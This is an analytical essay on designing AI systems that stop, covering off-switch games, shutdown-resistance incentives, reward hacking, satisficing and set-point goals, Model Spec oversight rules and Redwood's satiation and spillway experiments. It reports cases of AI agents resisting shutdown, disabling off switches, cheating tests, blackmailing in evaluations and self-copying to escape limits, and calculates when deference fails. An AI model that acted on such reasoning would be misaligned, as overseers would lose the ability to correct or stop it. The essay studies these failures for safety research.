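An agent that escaped every loop could still injure people. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed designing "feeling machines" around homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal state within safe limits. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) argues that the right kind of vulnerability could lead an agent to care about others.

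In their terms, an agent is vulnerable if events can damage the parts with which it senses, decides and acts. It is mortal if it can enter a terminal state, where nothing it does makes any further difference. A mortal agent has a reason to keep its options open, which they measure as "empowerment", the influence that its actions have on what happens next. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives the formula:

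I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about which state will follow, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning which action the agent took. If an agent has four equally likely actions that lead to four different outcomes, the result is 2 bits. In a terminal state, all four actions lead to the same outcome, so the result is zero.

The step from self-interest to care depends on living with others. Over a long life, other agents affect which options stay open to an agent, so it has a reason to keep those others functioning. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent without a fixed boundary between itself and the world may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

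They also expect such an agent to be cautious about irreversible actions. It would be more willing to take the lid off a glass jar than to smash the jar, because it can put the lid back. This caution is the part of the proposal that most resembles a built-in brake, and it could apply to actions that nobody thought to forbid.

Care that rests on usefulness may end when the usefulness does. A farmer, for example, keeps cattle healthy until it is time to sell them. Vulnerability does not guarantee concern for others either. Everyone who ever started a war was vulnerable and mortal, and Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which vulnerable artificial agents that could observe a partner's needs did not help until the experimenters made those needs part of the agents' own drives.

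Kiefer doubts that a digital simulation can care about anything. On this view, real motivation requires a system whose thinking is inseparable from its physical processes, so that the software dies with the hardware. Kiefer sees reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, as a symptom of lacking such motivation. For example, a cleaning robot might turn off its camera so that it registers no mess. But people do this too, even though their thinking is inseparable from their bodies and ends when they die. Heroin, for instance, gives its users a feeling of wellbeing without the conditions that normally produce it.

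Mortality also gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off. For an agent that values its future options, being off is a terminal state with zero empowerment. Promising to restart it later may not remove that reason, because Christov-Moore and colleagues define terminal states from the agent's own perspective, and an agent that is off cannot restart itself. Designers could penalise resistance, but a large enough gain could outweigh any fixed penalty, as with Sarma's boundaries.

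Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that their agents might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable agent may be easier to correct because it shares some human priorities. They have no experiment to support this second claim, and people share all of those priorities yet rarely agree to die because someone else thinks they have made a mistake. Kiefer also concedes that truly motivated AI raises worries about self-interest, but holds that agency is not fundamentally a drive to preserve a narrowly defined self at any cost. Even if that is right, an engineer would still have to build an agent whose wider sense of self included the person who can shut it down.

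### Burnout and deception

A speculative essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, suggests that exhaustion limits human deceit. It describes a person who keeps up a false front that conflicts with basic needs such as rest and companionship. The person can suppress those needs but can't delete them, and suppressing them takes energy. Eventually the person burns out and can no longer pursue long-term plans, including deceitful ones. An AI system able to rewrite its own goals could avoid that effort by deleting its principle of honesty if it got in the way of a plan. The claim covers only systems that can modify themselves, which excludes a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

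People can also easily escape inner conflict by deceiving themselves. Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, mentions a dictator who jails opponents and comes to believe that this is for the good of society. He then has no conflict left to suppress. Muraven thinks there are checks on this kind of self-deception, but they evidently don't always work. Burnout also affects nurses and teachers who are deceiving nobody, so a brake that responds to strain would stop an honest agent as readily as a dishonest one.

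Psychopathy is another difficulty for the essay's argument. The author answers that psychopaths either find it easier to suppress bodily signals or rarely manage elaborate deceptions. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can now explain both a deceiver who burns out and one who doesn't. The author suggests tests, such as checking whether people who use less metabolic energy to suppress these signals score higher on measures of psychopathy, but reports no results.

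When researchers gave the four-deck card game to people with and without psychopathy, those with psychopathy learnt less from their losses. This could suggest that callousness and weak internal penalties go together, but psychopaths still get hungry and tired, and stop to eat and sleep. Those signals help keep them alive without protecting anybody else.

The essay's author expects a self-modifying system to delete any artificial conscience it can reach. The essay therefore proposes a layer of rules that the rest of the system cannot edit, and does not recommend copying the body. If burnout does restrain human deceit, that would be a reason to make some part of an AI system hard to change, but that part would not need to feel or register exhaustion.

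### What fatigue can stop

Muraven makes more practical use of exhaustion, proposing that artificial agents be given "goal fatigue" similar to that of humans. People have many goals, and concentrating on one means suppressing the rest. In Muraven's account, this suppression weakens over time until another goal breaks through, even when the current activity is enjoyable and going well. People therefore stop painting or playing video games, and even heroin users stop for a while to do something else. Psychologists dispute how far human self-control wears out with use, but the design doesn't depend on the answer, because a program could lower the priority of whatever it had been doing longest.

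Such fatigue limits how long an agent does something at a stretch, but the agent may soon go back to it, as heroin users do. *Risky Business* (Bechara, 2003) compares people dependent on drugs with patients who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Both groups often deny or fail to notice that they have a problem, and both choose an immediate reward despite the risk to their future.

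Other people can cause overwork. Muraven allows that external rewards can override fatigue for a time, as when an employee works through the night for a bonus. The same could happen to an AI system with an internal signal like fatigue if its developers also trained it on ratings. If raters preferred the version that kept going, training would teach the system to keep going despite the signal.

The biological argument is still strong when stopping means having had enough, though a program can track a changing quantity without being alive. Recognising that a well-defined task is finished seems to require less. E.V.R. completed laboratory tests perfectly even though he lacked the signal that might have kept him away from the bad decks.

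The clinical evidence is less useful for prohibitions, because it mostly concerns actions that harm the person who takes them. An engineer who wants a robot to register a penalty when it burns someone else has to decide what counts as a burn and how much it matters. Like ratings, those decisions come from people and can be wrong in the same ways.

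## The argument that feedback can teach a system to stop

The British girl who felt no pain stopped biting her fingers because adults taught her not to. People who think human feedback can make an AI system stop have similar learning in mind. They think a model can learn a disposition to stop the same way it learns anything else, and that the disposition is then the model's own, wherever it came from.

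Suppose a model is fixing a bug and finds a file it isn't allowed to change. In some training runs it edits the file anyway, and in others it stops and asks for permission. If raters prefer the responses that ask, training makes asking more likely, and the finished model will then stop at such a file even when no rater is present.

The argument requires raters to recognise when stopping was the better choice, and the model to stop at least occasionally during training, so that there is something to reinforce. The habit must also carry over to situations that no rater saw, and critics doubt this most. The model doesn't have to feel anything or register a downside.

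### Pain also came from outside

Supporters can also appeal to evolution. Natural selection acts from outside the animal, just as rating acts from outside the model. Animals that injure themselves less tend to leave more offspring, so the inherited differences that protected them become more common. Over many generations, this produced nerves that make an animal lift its foot off a thorn at once. Those nerves use the sodium channel that didn't work in the six children from Pakistan.

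If natural selection could produce pain from outside, then the fact that human feedback also comes from outside doesn't prevent it from producing an internal brake. This is a good answer to anyone who says feedback can't produce one, including Sarma, who already accepts that selection left working brakes in human brains. The argument is much weaker as a prediction of what a few months of training will produce.

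Unlike human feedback, natural selection acted through real deaths, which had their effect even if nobody noticed the cause. An animal that kept walking on a broken foot tended to leave fewer offspring whether or not any other animal understood why. A model can earn a good rating by merely seeming careful, so ratings favour avoiding the damage that people can see rather than all damage.

Selection also had far more time than feedback training does, but training should need less. Animals have had nerves for more than 500 million years, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. Selection depends on random mutations, while gradient descent calculates how to change every weight in the network to improve the score. Training also starts with a network that has already learnt from a vast amount of human writing about when to stop, ask or refuse. Feedback may only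 need to get the model to act on that knowledge, which is much easier than evolving a nervous system.

A bigger problem is that ratings often cover very short episodes. Hunger and injury build up over an animal's life, so the animal benefits from a signal that builds up with them. A model whose raters compare single answers gains nothing by tracking strain over hours of work. If the comparison with evolution holds, training on single answers might teach a model when to end an answer, but a signal like fatigue would be more likely to come from training on long tasks where doing too much early on spoils the final result.

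Even the brakes that selection did produce can respond to the wrong thing. The urge to breathe comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide in the blood, much less from a lack of oxygen. For our ancestors, the two nearly always went together. But a swimmer who breathes rapidly before a dive gets rid of carbon dioxide without taking in much extra oxygen, and can pass out underwater before feeling a strong need to surface. If training works like evolution, we should expect it to produce some internal brakes that usually work but fail in unfamiliar conditions.

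### Paying for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, shows more directly how a score can teach restraint. It examines why models confidently state falsehoods. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

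"Why Language Models Hallucinate" puts much of the blame on how developers test models. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of a date therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

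Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and putting the penalty in the question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty at this level as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The 20% guess now earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or minus 2.2 points, on average. An answer with a 75% chance of being right averages 0, and one with a 90% chance averages 0.6. A model that maximises this score and judges its own confidence accurately will answer above 75% and decline to answer below it.

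According to Sarma, a system that maximises a single number never halts, but here the model holds back because it is maximising a single number. Sarma could fairly reply that this is still a trade-off, and that a large enough reward for answering would outweigh the penalty. But most people want a trade-off when the question is whether a guess is worth making.

Tests with known answers don't use human feedback, but human ratings could in principle produce the same scale. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" in 73% of comparisons, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer in 95%. The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula converts these percentages to gaps of about 1 point and 3 points. If "I don't know" scores 0, a correct answer scores about 1 and a wrong answer about minus 3, which match the marks in the test.

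For feedback to teach a model to stop, raters would have to know which answers are wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reward models inherit a common human preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. If raters can't tell a correct date from an invented one, both get the same score. If they also prefer any date to none, training will teach the model not to admit ignorance.

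A model can only follow a confidence threshold if it has some indication of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's internal activations carry information about the accuracy of its answers, so training may be able to use that information. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some wrong answers are common human misconceptions rather than random guesses. Models may repeat these consistently, so methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers can miss them. A penalty for mistakes won't make a model abstain when it is confident in a wrong answer.

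Choosing the right penalty is also hard. Kalai and colleagues say it would ideally reflect the likely real harm of an error, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They settle for stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary. Their scheme also treats all errors alike, which is tolerable in a quiz about birthdays but not for an agent whose errors can range from misspelling a file name to deleting the file.

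### The off-switch game

An agent that isn't sure what to do can also ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

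Suppose the robot believes that an act has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 20% chance of costing 20 points. The person knows which it is. The robot's options then have these average values:

- If it acts immediately, it gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits and the person always judges correctly, she allows the good act and blocks the bad one, so it gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

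Waiting is worth 4 points more than acting immediately, because the person's judgement prevents an average loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either well or badly. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person would press it only if the act were bad for her, so it needs no fear of punishment or special rule about switches.

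This reasoning depends on the person's choice giving the robot information. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and would gain nothing by waiting for it.

Real people are somewhere in between. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, whether the act is good or bad. When she is wrong, she blocks the good act and allows the bad one, which gives an average of minus 4. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e, which is better than acting immediately only if e is below one third. If she is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is worth 4.4, slightly better than acting immediately. If she is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth only 3.2, and a robot that maximises expected value will act without her.

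Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a somewhat different model, in which people err less often when more is at stake, but deference can also fail in it. In their example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is an unreliable judge, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

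The toddler example is less reassuring when applied to a very capable AI system with an ordinary adult in charge. With the same payoffs, a robot that is 95% sure that the act is good will stop deferring once the person errs more than about 10% of the time. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 2%. Few people would err that rarely when judging a complicated plan drawn up by an AI system. These limits would be the same even if the robot's confidence were misplaced.

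*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty. The standard reward model in human feedback training has this weakness because it gives each response a single number with no margin of error. The result therefore supports changing how systems learn from people, and it doesn't imply that a model trained on ratings will defer.

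A robot with no idea what its user wants is safe but useless, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and decide for itself.

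### Being unsure about the wrong thing

The proof also assumes that the robot's uncertainty includes the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when a programming error breaks this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the more general theory behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 points or minus 50 to a person, who knows which value is correct. A safe alternative is worth 1 point. There is a 90% chance that the programmers gave the robot the right reward function and a 10% chance that the function contains a sign error, which adds 52 points in the bad case instead of subtracting them. With this error, the robot calculates that the risky act is worth either 2 points or 54.

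This robot is still uncertain, as it should be under the theory. But both outcomes it considers possible are better than the 1 point for the safe act or the 0 for shutting down, so it carries on whatever the person tells it, even when she tells it to shut down. In 5% of games the sign error coincides with a harmful act, and she loses 50 points. That lowers her average by 2.5 points, which is more than the most she can gain in a single game.

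If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can do well again, averaging 0.9 points. But this works only until the robot finds a way to avoid situations where she can give the command. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something much easier to get right than all of the robot's beliefs, such as one small module that engineers have checked.

The sign error is an extreme case, but a reward model can be wrong in less obvious ways. If raters consistently reward a harmful habit because it looks helpful, a system that learns their values from those ratings could infer with high confidence that the habit is good, and would then have little reason to ask about it.

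### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company says that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version includes a separate section on accepting correction and shutdown.

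The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its guidelines for AI behavior, with the August version, which already prohibited models from aiming to escape shutdown. The revision has a new section under which a model must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must obey an order to pause. It must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, even indirectly. If it disagrees with a decision, it should say so through legitimate channels. No instruction in a conversation can override these rules.

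The section also requires the model to treat its own judgement as fallible even when it is confident. The robot in the off-switch game has less incentive to defer as its confidence grows, and can stop deferring altogether. A model that follows the rule will still accept a legitimate order to stop, even if it is 99% sure that the order is a mistake. This leaves open whether training can make a model follow the rule that strictly.

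Other parts of the Spec are about checking before continuing. In one example, a user has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a lava cake. Under the Spec, ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing are both mistakes. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait before deciding.

OpenAI also now lets users explicitly set aside the principle on limiting and communicating side effects, which no one could previously override in conversation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz regrets this change but welcomes the new section on oversight. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, a model could learn every example perfectly without learning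 when to stop in cases where those reasons conflict.

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet the goal described in the Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and follow the principles, and plans to share results later.

### Teaching the reasons

One problem with training a model on examples of good behaviour is that the examples usually fit several different rules. If a model sees an assistant decline to delete a user's photographs, it could learn never to delete photographs, never to delete anything, or never to do something irreversible without permission. Only the last rule would stop it from sending an unapproved payment.

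Anthropic proposes an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, called model spec midtraining, to help a model learn the intended rule. The model first trains on a varied set of artificial documents about its guidelines and the reasons for them. Then, in fine-tuning, it trains on examples of the behaviour. The idea is that a model that already knows the reasons will draw the right lesson from the examples.

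Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that Anthropic also compared ways of making Claude less likely to commit blackmail in tests that tempt it to. Claude originally resorted to blackmail in 22% of tests. Training on good responses reduced this to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3%. In another comparison, about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the tests.

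The second comparison matters more for stopping, because a real agent will meet situations that don't resemble its training. Anthropic found that training on cases similar to the tests improved the test results but not those of separate automated audits. Such training can make matters worse, because the tests no longer detect a problem that is still there. Anthropic did improve Claude's behaviour by training it on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, even though these were very different from the tests.

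These results still don't establish what Claude has learnt. A commenter on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objects that Claude may have learnt something that only correlated with good values in the training material. Like the swimmer's urge to breathe, this would work well until conditions changed.

The results also don't show that human feedback alone is enough. A model trained on documents and stories learns by predicting text, without anyone rating its answers. If this training produces a reliable brake, Sarma is wrong that training from outside can't create one, but that wouldn't show that ratings are sufficient. The shutdown rule in the Model Spec also depends on people, because even a model that obeyed it perfectly would keep going until someone with authority noticed a problem and told it to stop.

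## Goals that can be fully met

A shopper who wants six eggs goes home once he has six. Some researchers want AI systems to have bounded goals like this. How well such a goal restrains a system depends on which of several mathematical definitions of "enough" the designers use.

### Three formulas for enough

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for an option that is good enough. A satisficing agent may choose any plan π for which

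U(π) ≥ t

Here U(π) is how well the agent expects plan π to do, and t is a threshold. Suppose the agent has to obtain 100 paperclips and will accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Ordering them from a shop has a 97% chance, and seizing the shop has a 99% chance. A maximiser would seize the shop. A satisficer accepts both plans, so it takes whichever acceptable plan it finds first, even if that plan is to seize the shop.

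A set-point goal discourages excess as well. For an amount x and a target T,

score = −(x − T)²

With a target of 10, moving from 8 to 9 raises the score by 3, from −4 to −1. Moving from 9 to 10 raises it by 1. Moving from 10 to 11 lowers it by 1, and moving from 10 to 20 lowers it by 100.

Appetite works in a similar way. The reward for eating shrinks as the animal eats and eventually turns negative. If the first helping is worth 6 points and each further helping is worth 4 fewer than the last, the second is worth 2 and the third is worth −2, so the animal stops after two. By evening it is hungry and the first helping is worth 6 again. An animal without this feedback would eat itself to death as soon as it found a surplus. The feedback can be badly tuned for new surroundings. People rarely drink dangerous amounts of water, but many overeat now that rich food is cheap and plentiful. An engineer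 who chooses the level at which a machine's reward turns negative could make the same kind of mistake.

An agent whose wants come and go can also be exploited. It might sell a trader a sandwich for $1 after lunch and buy it back for $5 before dinner, losing $4 a day. This problem is fairly mild, because the trader has to wait for the agent to get hungry again.

The third formula gives diminishing returns. A common version adds up the natural logarithms of what the agent has:

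score = ln x₁ + ln x₂

Holdings of 9 and 1 have the same plain sum as holdings of 5 and 5, which is 10. The sum of their logarithms is 2.20 for the first pair and 3.22 for the second, so an agent that maximizes it prefers balance. But a logarithm never stops rising. Doubling a holding adds 0.69 to the score, whether from 5 to 10 or from 5 billion to 10 billion. An agent that can double its money cheaply will therefore keep doing so, and diminishing returns alone don't give it a stop condition.

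### Several needs at once

Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety tests modelled on biology and economics, recommends giving an agent many set points together. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), which Pihlakas published with a co-author listed as Three Laws, proposes adding up the squared distances, each with a weight for its importance:

score = −[w₁(x₁ − T₁)² + w₂(x₂ − T₂)² + …]

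Pihlakas points out that eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink. If the targets for food and water are both 10 and the weights are both 1, an agent with 20 units of food and no water scores −200, while one with 10 units of each scores 0. Under a plain sum, both agents would score 20.

According to Pihlakas, an agent whose goals can be fully met has less reason to go to extremes, because pushing one quantity far usually moves others away from their targets. Once every target is met, the agent stops instead of looking for further improvements. Safety checks should be limited in the same way. An agent with an unlimited safety goal might use all its resources to confirm that it has never harmed anyone, and nobody would build or pay for such a machine.

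Harm to people can be one of the quantities, with a target of zero, but squared distances are poorly suited to preventing it because they change least near the target. With equal weights, an agent that is 10 units short on its task gains 19 points by getting one unit closer, and loses only 1 point if this raises the number of injuries from zero to one. It loses 3 points for the second injury and 5 for the third, so the penalty for each further injury increases only after someone has been hurt. A larger weight on injuries would help, but an agent far enough from its task target would still accept the first injury, as it would under any fixed penalty.

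Pihlakas accepts that most safety objectives in this design are "soft" constraints, which the agent can trade off up to a point. For an objective such as not killing people, Pihlakas suggests a very high weight or strict priority, but warns that strict priority can cause extreme losses elsewhere. Pihlakas reports successfully using mixtures of hard and soft limits in work-scheduling software for 15 years. This is good evidence that the calculations are practical, though a scheduling program has no opportunity to seize anything.

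The post also argues that such agents would be easier to correct, because an agent that has reached its targets has no strong reason to stop people from giving it new ones. But this doesn't follow from the formula. If the target is 10 and the agent learns that its owner plans to raise it to 50, that future scores −1,600 under the formula, which gives the agent a reason to resist. The designers could instead have the agent aim at whatever the target is at the time, but it would then gain by persuading the owner to choose a target it has already reached. Pihlakas wants agents that expect their targets to change and neither resist nor cause the changes, and says that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

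Some of the other open problems are more practical. An agent that tried to keep food and water perfectly balanced would spend all its time running between them and end up short of both. A target it can never reach stays the furthest from being met and could take up all its attention, so it needs a way to give up on some targets. People also want some things, such as savings, to grow without limit. Pihlakas would give these diminishing returns and balance them against the set points, but the set points can dominate. If an agent misses one by 10 units, it loses 100 points. If its savings are scored by their logarithm, it would have to multiply them by about 10⁴³ to make up that loss.

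### Thresholds for a language model

Designers can apply satisficing to an existing language model without retraining it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this with a method named SITAlign, which steers a model's answer as the model writes it. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness. SITAlign makes the answer as helpful as it can, provided that the expected harmlessness score stays at or above a threshold:

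maximise E[helpfulness] − β · KL, subject to E[harmlessness] ≥ t

The KL term limits movement away from the original model, as it does in human feedback training. Before each token, SITAlign takes the ten most likely candidates and estimates how a finished answer would score if it continued from each one. It then calculates how much weight harmlessness needs for the answer to meet the threshold.

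To choose a threshold, the researchers had a small model write 20 answers to each of a set of test prompts and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. The harmlessness scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers set −12 as the threshold for "good enough".

The researchers compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. SITAlign did 22.3% better on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the original model's, and still met its harmlessness threshold. The weighted mixture did better on harmlessness. When the researchers raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, while the harmlessness ratings rose slightly and then levelled off. This supports the claim that beyond some point, a judge would notice little improvement from a higher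 harmlessness score.

SITAlign is limited as a way to make a system stop. Its threshold applies to an expected score, so a particular answer can fall below it, and up to a tenth of the answers above −12 may have been harmful. The method bounds the secondary goal and maximises the main one, helpfulness, without a ceiling. Pihlakas recommends the reverse for a task such as making 100 paperclips. The SITAlign paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

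### Paying off cheap wants

All these designs assume that engineers decide what the agent wants. Training may instead leave a model with wants that nobody chose, such as a wish for a high score from whatever grades its work. Alex Mallen proposes satisfying some of them in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026. (Redwood Research is a non-profit organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad motives.)

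Mallen compares these wants to hunger. Being hungry doesn't make someone a bad person, but almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to ensure that people can get food honestly. A wish for high scores may be easier to satisfy than hunger. The developers could calculate a training update with the maximum reward and apply it to a copy of the model that they never deploy. This would work only if the model doesn't care which copy gets the update. A wish to influence the deployed model, disable monitoring or shape the distant future would not be easy to satisfy.

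The procedure is meant to find out how much the developers must give:

1. The developers take a task of the kind the model does in ordinary use.
2. They fix a neutral outcome that the model gets if they catch it undermining their control, such as no payment or an average score.
3. They offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
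4. They adjust the payment until the model is roughly indifferent between the two.
5. They repeat this for many kinds of task, and then pay the model at that level in ordinary use unless they catch it undermining them.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the model and the best cheap outcome is worth 1, indifference means the payment is worth 0.99. A model that gets only 0.3 by cooperating would be tempted by any scheme with more than a 30% chance of getting it the best cheap outcome, while a model that expects 0.99 would need a chance above 99%. If the model thinks there is only a 90% chance that the developers will pay, cooperation is worth 0.891, and a scheme with a 90% chance of success becomes attractive. The developers therefore have to keep their promises even during the experiments.

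Mallen tried an informal version on Claude 4.6 Opus through the ordinary chat interface, pasting in a draft of the proposal and asking how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution. Claude could choose $50 for a charity plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance, instead of 99%, of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation, it chose the donation but denied having the kind of wants the draft described. In another, it declined to choose.

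Two conversations are very little evidence, and the first offer was flawed. The guaranteed option was at least as good as the best result of the gamble, so any sensible chooser would have taken it. In the second conversation, a summary of Claude's reasoning included a denial that it was "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen suspects that Claude may have regarded such wants as unwelcome. The full procedure would rely more on what a model does in real tasks than on what it tells the developers about itself, but it too will fail if the model thinks revealing a want is risky. It also can't measure wants that carry over from one task to another. If a model wants its weights stored permanently, the developers can't honestly offer that prize 50 times, because they will either store the weights or not.

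A more serious worry is what drives a model after developers have satisfied its easy wants. Mallen gives the example of a model whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and harmful. Once the easy ones are satisfied, the ambitious 10% drives nearly everything the model does, although it could still lose what the developers give it if they catch it misbehaving. A government that feeds people who hate it may similarly give them the time and energy to organise a rebellion. To know that satisfying a model's easy wants is safe, developers would have to show that almost all of its unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is much harder than finding a few that are.

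Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that some ambitious want will almost always remain. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people stop wanting oxygen once they have enough but may go on wanting to improve the world. A person with both wants is never fully satisfied. They argue that the more complicated an AI system's wants are, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit. Mallen agrees that payment won't restrain a vastly superhuman system that isn't mostly aligned. The proposal is mainly for earlier models that cannot yet take over, and whose wish for high scores spoils safety research that people can't easily check.

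Giving a model the reward it seeks could also reduce its effort. Seeking reward may be what keeps it working after its code has failed the tests ten times. Developers can measure the drop in effort and perhaps reverse it with training, but that training might also make the model harder to satisfy.

### Training in a want that developers can satisfy

Much cheating by models may be a reflex that offering them something they want would not change. A model that has learnt to end a program early whenever a test looks difficult may do so without wanting anything. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposed giving models a single wish for score, one that can be fully satisfied, before the training that tends to teach cheating. The wish is meant to give the pressure to cheat a safe outlet, as a dam's spillway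 does for excess water. In use, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so that the wish is satisfied and its better motives guide its behaviour.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, published a few days later, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained it on documents about a fictional AI system with such a wish, and then on 200 examples in which the system was unsatisfied and cheated. In the main training, every programming problem came with one wrong test, so honest solutions always failed and the model learnt to write in the expected answers. Afterwards, when told that its score was already 1, it cheated on about 10% of new problems, compared with about 100% without the 200 examples.

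The 10% figure is encouraging, but the model may have learnt a simpler lesson than the researchers intended, which was to cheat when the instructions included one label and behave when they included another. When it was "unsatisfied", it kept cheating even on easy problems with correct tests. Aiming for a high score wouldn't explain this, because an honest answer would have earned full marks. The cheating in the 200 examples was also the same type as in the main training, whereas real developers may not know in advance how their models will cheat.

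### Making certain, and getting help

Even if an AI's goal can be fully met, the AI can be uncertain whether it has met it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It could use any amount of energy to become more certain that the car was red, and build defences so that no one could ever paint it blue.

Set points can make this worse. Suppose an agent has a target of 10, loses points equal to the squared distance from it, and is equally likely to end up with 8 or 12. Its average is on target, but either outcome scores −4, so it would give up as much as 4 points to remove the doubt. The expected squared distance from a target is the squared distance of the average plus the variance, so uncertainty directly lowers the expected score. If designers gave full marks for anything between 8 and 12, the agent in this example would have no reason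 to do more. A satisficer that accepts a 95% chance of success also has no reason to pursue certainty.

A reply to Pihlakas's post raises a problem that those changes don't solve. The commenter imagines an AI system whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The system is also lazy, in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own code and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

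Suppose success is worth 1 point and each precaution subtracts 0.001 points for effort. The first precaution raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009 points, so the agent takes it. A second would raise it to 99.99%, a gain of only 0.0009, so the agent stops. But if launching the copy subtracts 0.0005 points and removes nearly all the remaining doubt, worth 0.001, the agent scores higher by launching it, because the penalty covers only the agent's own effort and not the copy's.

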